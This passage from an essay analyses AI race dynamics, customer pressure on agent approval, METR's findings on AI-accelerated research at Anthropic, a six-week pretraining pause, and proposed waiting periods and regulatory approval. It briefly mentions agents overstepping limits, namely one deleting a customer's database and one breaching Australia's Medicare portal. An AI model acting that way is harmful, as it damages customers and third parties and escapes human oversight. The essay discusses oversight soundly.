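The race for a first powerful AI differs from ordinary competition between products. In the model of this race, one team wins everything and a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that sells agents has to keep its customers, and its rivals may gain from its accidents. If one company's agent deletes a customer's database, the customer can switch to a rival.

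The model also assumes that removing approval always makes a product more competitive, but customers care about losses as well as speed. By the earlier arithmetic on errands, a ten-second approval can be well worth a traveller's time for a non-refundable €300 hotel booking but not for a €5 purchase. A company that wanted this customer would ask for approval only for the hotel. Competition for careful customers would therefore favour selective approval and would not push s to zero.

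This protection depends on customers suffering the harm themselves and knowing what caused it. They may not notice a rare fault, or may blame themselves for choosing the wrong setting. They also have little reason to pay for safety when the agent harms somebody else, as when OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare portal. The race model fits harm to others better. Naked access to US stock exchanges was closer to such a race, because customers gained speed while brokers and the wider market bore much of the risk.

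Safety can also attract employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, safety would add to a company's score as well as subtract from it. Amodei offers no figures, and he accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by leading the field, Anthropic encourages others to develop AI faster as well as more safely.

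### Faster research and a six-week delay

Events in November 2026 are a limited test of whether companies give up speed for safety. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

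*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment in which researchers interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

These figures support Branwen's view that agents make their owners more competitive. They don't show how much of the gain came from loosening approval, because METR didn't compare research under different approval rules. Still, if a company's agents help build its next model, slow approval hurts both its product and its research.

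Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In the race model, such secrecy can reduce the danger, because companies that don't know how close their rivals are have less reason to cut safety. But the model has no regulator, and a real regulator would need that information. METR's access let it question Anthropic's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

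On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

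Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought it would make much less difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that their model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Other research continues during a 42-day pause in one stage, so the pause delays overall progress by far less than 42 days. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing six weeks would shorten it by half, while losing three days would shorten it by about 3%.

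Either figure fits the race model, because a team with a lead can put some effort into safety and stay ahead. If the forecasters are right, the delay is only weak evidence that a company will make a large sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

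The delay also concerns the pace of training rather than the approval of agents' actions. Anthropic had made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users three months earlier. A company can slow its training and still give its agents more freedom, because a training delay happens once, whereas human approval interrupts every customer many times a day.

Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to approval. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable AI. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule as AI takes over more research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months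 and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

A waiting period delays a model without requiring anyone to judge it. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a dangerous model. Together, the two rules would give an outside approver weeks to examine each new model, and one decision could cover millions of later actions. As with plan approval, the approver would know little about those actions in advance.
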